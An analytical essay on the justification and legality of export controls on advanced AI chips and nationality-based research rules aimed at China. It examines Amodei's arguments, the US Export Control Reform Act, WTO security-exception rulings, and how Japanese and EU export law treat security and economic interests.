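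From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. In 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for allegedly concealing ties to China, but they dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme partly because many people thought it was biased against scientists of Chinese origin.

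Amodei told Schneider that his position "isn't about Chinese people versus American people", and that he would welcome DeepSeek's engineers at Anthropic or another American company. He said his concern was authoritarian government. The distinction is reasonable, but a rule based on citizenship does not make it, so a student who left China to escape its government faces the same suspicion as one the PLA sent.

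Nationality rules are harder to justify under the necessity test than the chip ban is, because officials can ask where a person has worked and who pays them, but can't tell how a chip will be used in three years. These rules may also harm security. According to the think tank MacroPolo, people with first degrees from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those with first degrees from the United States. If a few thousand of them went home, China would gain expertise that chip controls could not take away.

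### Holding another country behind

China's government objects most strongly to the idea that the United States has the right to decide how far China can develop. No state owes a likely enemy equal weapons, so there is little wrong with a policy that keeps the PLA's hackers a year behind. Keeping China permanently behind in science and industry is much harder to defend, because most of what China would lose has nothing to do with attacking anyone.

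Amodei told Schneider that a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible, that the plan wasn't to "crush our adversaries", and that in the long run everyone should have all the uses of AI under some form of international governance. But in his essay on DeepSeek, he argued that well-enforced controls would make "a unipolar world with the US ahead" more likely, and that a temporary lead might become a durable one. A Chinese reader could fairly ask whether the controls are meant to lead to shared access under international governance or to a lasting US lead.

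Supporters could answer by naming a condition that would end the controls, such as a verified agreement on military AI or a settlement over Taiwan that both sides trusted. American law contains no such condition, and without one nobody can check whether the restrictions are still necessary.

### China's use of the same argument

The five-step argument could apply to China as well as the United States. China also thinks a war is possible. American and Japanese AI would make its opponents stronger, and China could weaken them by withholding rare earths or by keeping its best models from their companies. If it judged retaliation bearable, it would have sufficient reason to restrict. China's ban on dual-use exports to Japan follows this pattern closely. 404 Media similarly replied to Amodei's essay that China isn't the only country that can use AI for military purposes.

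Someone who argues from security alone has to accept that Japan and China are both acting prudently and that neither can accuse the other of doing wrong. Japan could still build up stockpiles or threaten a response, but it couldn't call China's mineral ban unfair while defending its own controls on the same grounds.

Most supporters would rather say that the cases differ. China threatens to take Taiwan by force, while Japan and Taiwan aren't threatening to seize anything from China, and a restriction that helps prevent an attack is better than one that makes an attack easier. That is a good answer, but it is a moral one. It relies on who would be the aggressor, so an advocate who uses it is no longer making a security-only argument. (China would dispute the description, since it regards Taiwan as its own territory.)

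### What American law says about economic costs

The US Congress took economic objections into account in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose policy section says the government should use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". The section also allows controls on goods that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and so harm American security. Because this provision mentions military but not economic potential, it provides little support for economic warfare.

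The section also treats some economic losses as security losses. Under it, national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, and that leadership requires companies to compete in world markets. Officials must keep checking how the controls affect both American leadership and companies' ability to compete, and may use their powers only to further all of the section's objectives. If Triolo is right that the government never did a cost-benefit analysis of the 2022 rules, it is doubtful that officials fully considered the economy.

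A company would struggle to win a lawsuit on this basis, because the act exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. Enforcing the policy is mainly up to Congress, which is about to tighten the controls.

The same section contains some of China's best evidence. China's complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) quotes the passage on leadership to argue that the United States is using security as a pretext for protecting its technological advantage.

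### The WTO's security exception

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main treaty on trade in goods. Article I requires each member to treat all other members alike, and Article XI bans most limits on exports other than taxes. A licence that exporters need for China but not for Belgium seems to break Article I and may break Article XI. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls the question surprisingly close, because no ruling has settled how these rules apply to security controls.

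The main American defence would be Article XXI. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations. Here, the action would have to relate to trade that supplies a military establishment, or be taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations".

Czechoslovakia tested the security exception in 1949 by complaining about American export licences aimed at Eastern Europe. It argued that almost anything could add to a country's "war potential", so an exception based on that idea would cover ordinary peacetime industry. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 and hardly discussed whether the licences broke the other rules.

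No WTO panel interpreted Article XXI until 2019. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and claimed that only it could judge its own security needs. The United States largely agreed, but the panel did not. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints much of the panel's reasoning. The panel held that a government may decide what is necessary, but that a panel may check whether an emergency exists. The government must also act in good faith, so its measure must have a plausible connection to the security interest. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

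A panel applied the good-faith test more strictly in 2020, in a case about Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing a Qatari company's programmes. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, but it couldn't see how refusing to prosecute the broadcaster made Saudi Arabia safer.

The United States lost its own cases in December 2022. It had justified tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium by arguing that a worldwide glut threatened industries its armed forces needed. The panel found no war or other emergency (WTO, 2022). Later that month another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. That panel described an emergency as a situation "of the utmost gravity", in which relations between countries have broken down or nearly broken down.

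### Whether a possible war counts as an emergency

China filed its complaint over chips on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. It has expanded the complaint three times but hasn't asked for a panel. The US Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending. The United States agreed to talks but insisted that the WTO can't review security decisions. It let Taiwan join the talks and refused Russia's request to join.

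The 2019 panel's ruling gave the United States some support. The panel defined an emergency to include "latent armed conflict" and "heightened tension or crisis", as well as actual fighting. It also considered the treaty's negotiating history. In 1947 an American negotiator gave the example of the period before the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, when it strictly controlled its exports. Those controls included the oil embargo on Japan.

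The United States and China are at peace, whereas war was already under way in Europe and Asia in 1941. A 10 per cent chance of war at some point isn't an emergency today. To claim one, the United States would have to rely on current military tension around Taiwan. Its recent conduct would make it harder to describe relations as close to breaking down, since the two presidents held talks in Shenzhen in November 2026 and the US government has licensed H200 chips for China.

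Legal scholars disagree about how strict the test is. Kim (2025) reads the rulings as limiting the security exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations, which the United States would fail to show. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) discusses how the steel case would have gone if the United States had named a different emergency. A threat to Taiwan would have been a stronger basis for invoking the exception than a steel glut.

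Taiwan, a WTO member in its own right, could make a much stronger case than the United States. Chinese forces regularly exercise around the island, and the 2019 panel's definition covers instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". Japan's case would be weaker than Taiwan's but stronger than the Netherlands'. Like the security-only argument, the emergency clause most strongly supports the countries that would be nearest the fighting.

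### Chips that supply an army

Jaffe thinks the United States would do better to rely on the clause about supplying a military establishment, which requires no emergency. Ikeda (2023) proposes that a panel applying this clause consider how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive they are, and whether the restricting country faces military tension. Restrictions on advanced AI chips would score fairly high on all three, and the PLA's requests for Nvidia hardware would be useful evidence.

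Article XXI(b)(ii) of the GATT covers trade carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". A shop that buys chips to predict demand for shoes has no such purpose, even if the PLA later benefits. *The unsettled governance of the dual-use items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* treats this wording as a safeguard against abuse, but warns that it is unclear how much proof a panel should demand. A panel would probably uphold a ban on sales to PLA suppliers, but it might reject a ban on sales to the whole country unless it accepted that officials can't tell which buyers supply the PLA.

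### Winning without a remedy

Even if China clearly won at the WTO, the controls would probably stay in place. The WTO's appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses can appeal to the empty court, and the ruling then never takes effect. The United States did this with the steel reports, according to METI's Japanese-language account of the case. On the day the panel published them, USTR (2022) said the United States had held for more than 70 years that the WTO can't review national security issues.

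In March 2026 the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposed making that position official through a binding interpretation of Article XXI, agreed by the members. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the paper as calling lawsuits over essential security "futile" and saying that each member should decide for itself. Such an interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the members. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reported that the WTO's conference that month ended in impasse and that the American reform agenda didn't move forward.

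The proposal would also protect China. Japan has considered a WTO case against the Chinese export-control law behind the mineral ban, and under the American interpretation China could end such a case by saying that the ban protected its security. In 2014, Japan, the European Union and the United States won a case against earlier Chinese limits on rare earths, but that case did not involve the security exception.

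### What Japanese and EU law allow

Japanese and EU law don't require an emergency for export restrictions, so a possible war is enough to justify them. Both bodies of law differ from American law in how they treat economic interests and in how far courts can check the government.

| Law | Security reasons it accepts | Role of economic interests | Who can check the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Export Control Reform Act | Another country's military potential, among others | Officials must consider the effect on the US economy | Mainly Congress |
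| Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | International peace and security, and Japan's own | A separate reason for some restrictions | Japanese courts |
| EU dual-use regulation | Public security, military use and weapons of mass destruction | Not a listed reason for national controls | National courts and the EU's Court of Justice |
| GATT Article XXI | Essential security interests, in listed situations | Not a valid reason | WTO panels, with no working appeals |

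In 1969 the Tokyo District Court rejected a security justification for export restrictions. It found that the government had wrongly stopped companies from sending goods on CoCom's lists to an exhibition in China, because the trade law of the time allowed such restrictions only for economic reasons, but it awarded no damages. The Japanese parliament strengthened the law's security provisions in 1987, after Toshiba Machine had illegally sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. The government can now require a licence for goods that could threaten international peace and security. A later amendment also allows it to restrict trade for Japan's own security, and it has used this power against North Korea.

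Each EU government issues its own export licences under a common regulation. If goods aren't on the EU's list, a member state may still control them "for reasons of public security" or to protect human rights. The Netherlands relied on this power for its 2023 rule on lithography machines. The regulation doesn't list two of the Dutch minister's stated aims, preserving technological leadership and avoiding dependence on others, as reasons for such controls, though her government could argue that they affect public security.

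The EU's Court of Justice interpreted public security broadly in two cases in 1995. One concerned a German company that wanted to send a furnace to Libya, and the other concerned chemicals for Iraq. The court accepted that a serious disturbance to foreign relations could threaten a member state's security, even if nobody was about to attack it. But it also told national courts to check that a restriction was necessary and appropriate. ASML could therefore ask a Dutch judge whether a ban on its least capable machines improved security. An American exporter would find it much harder to bring that question before a court.
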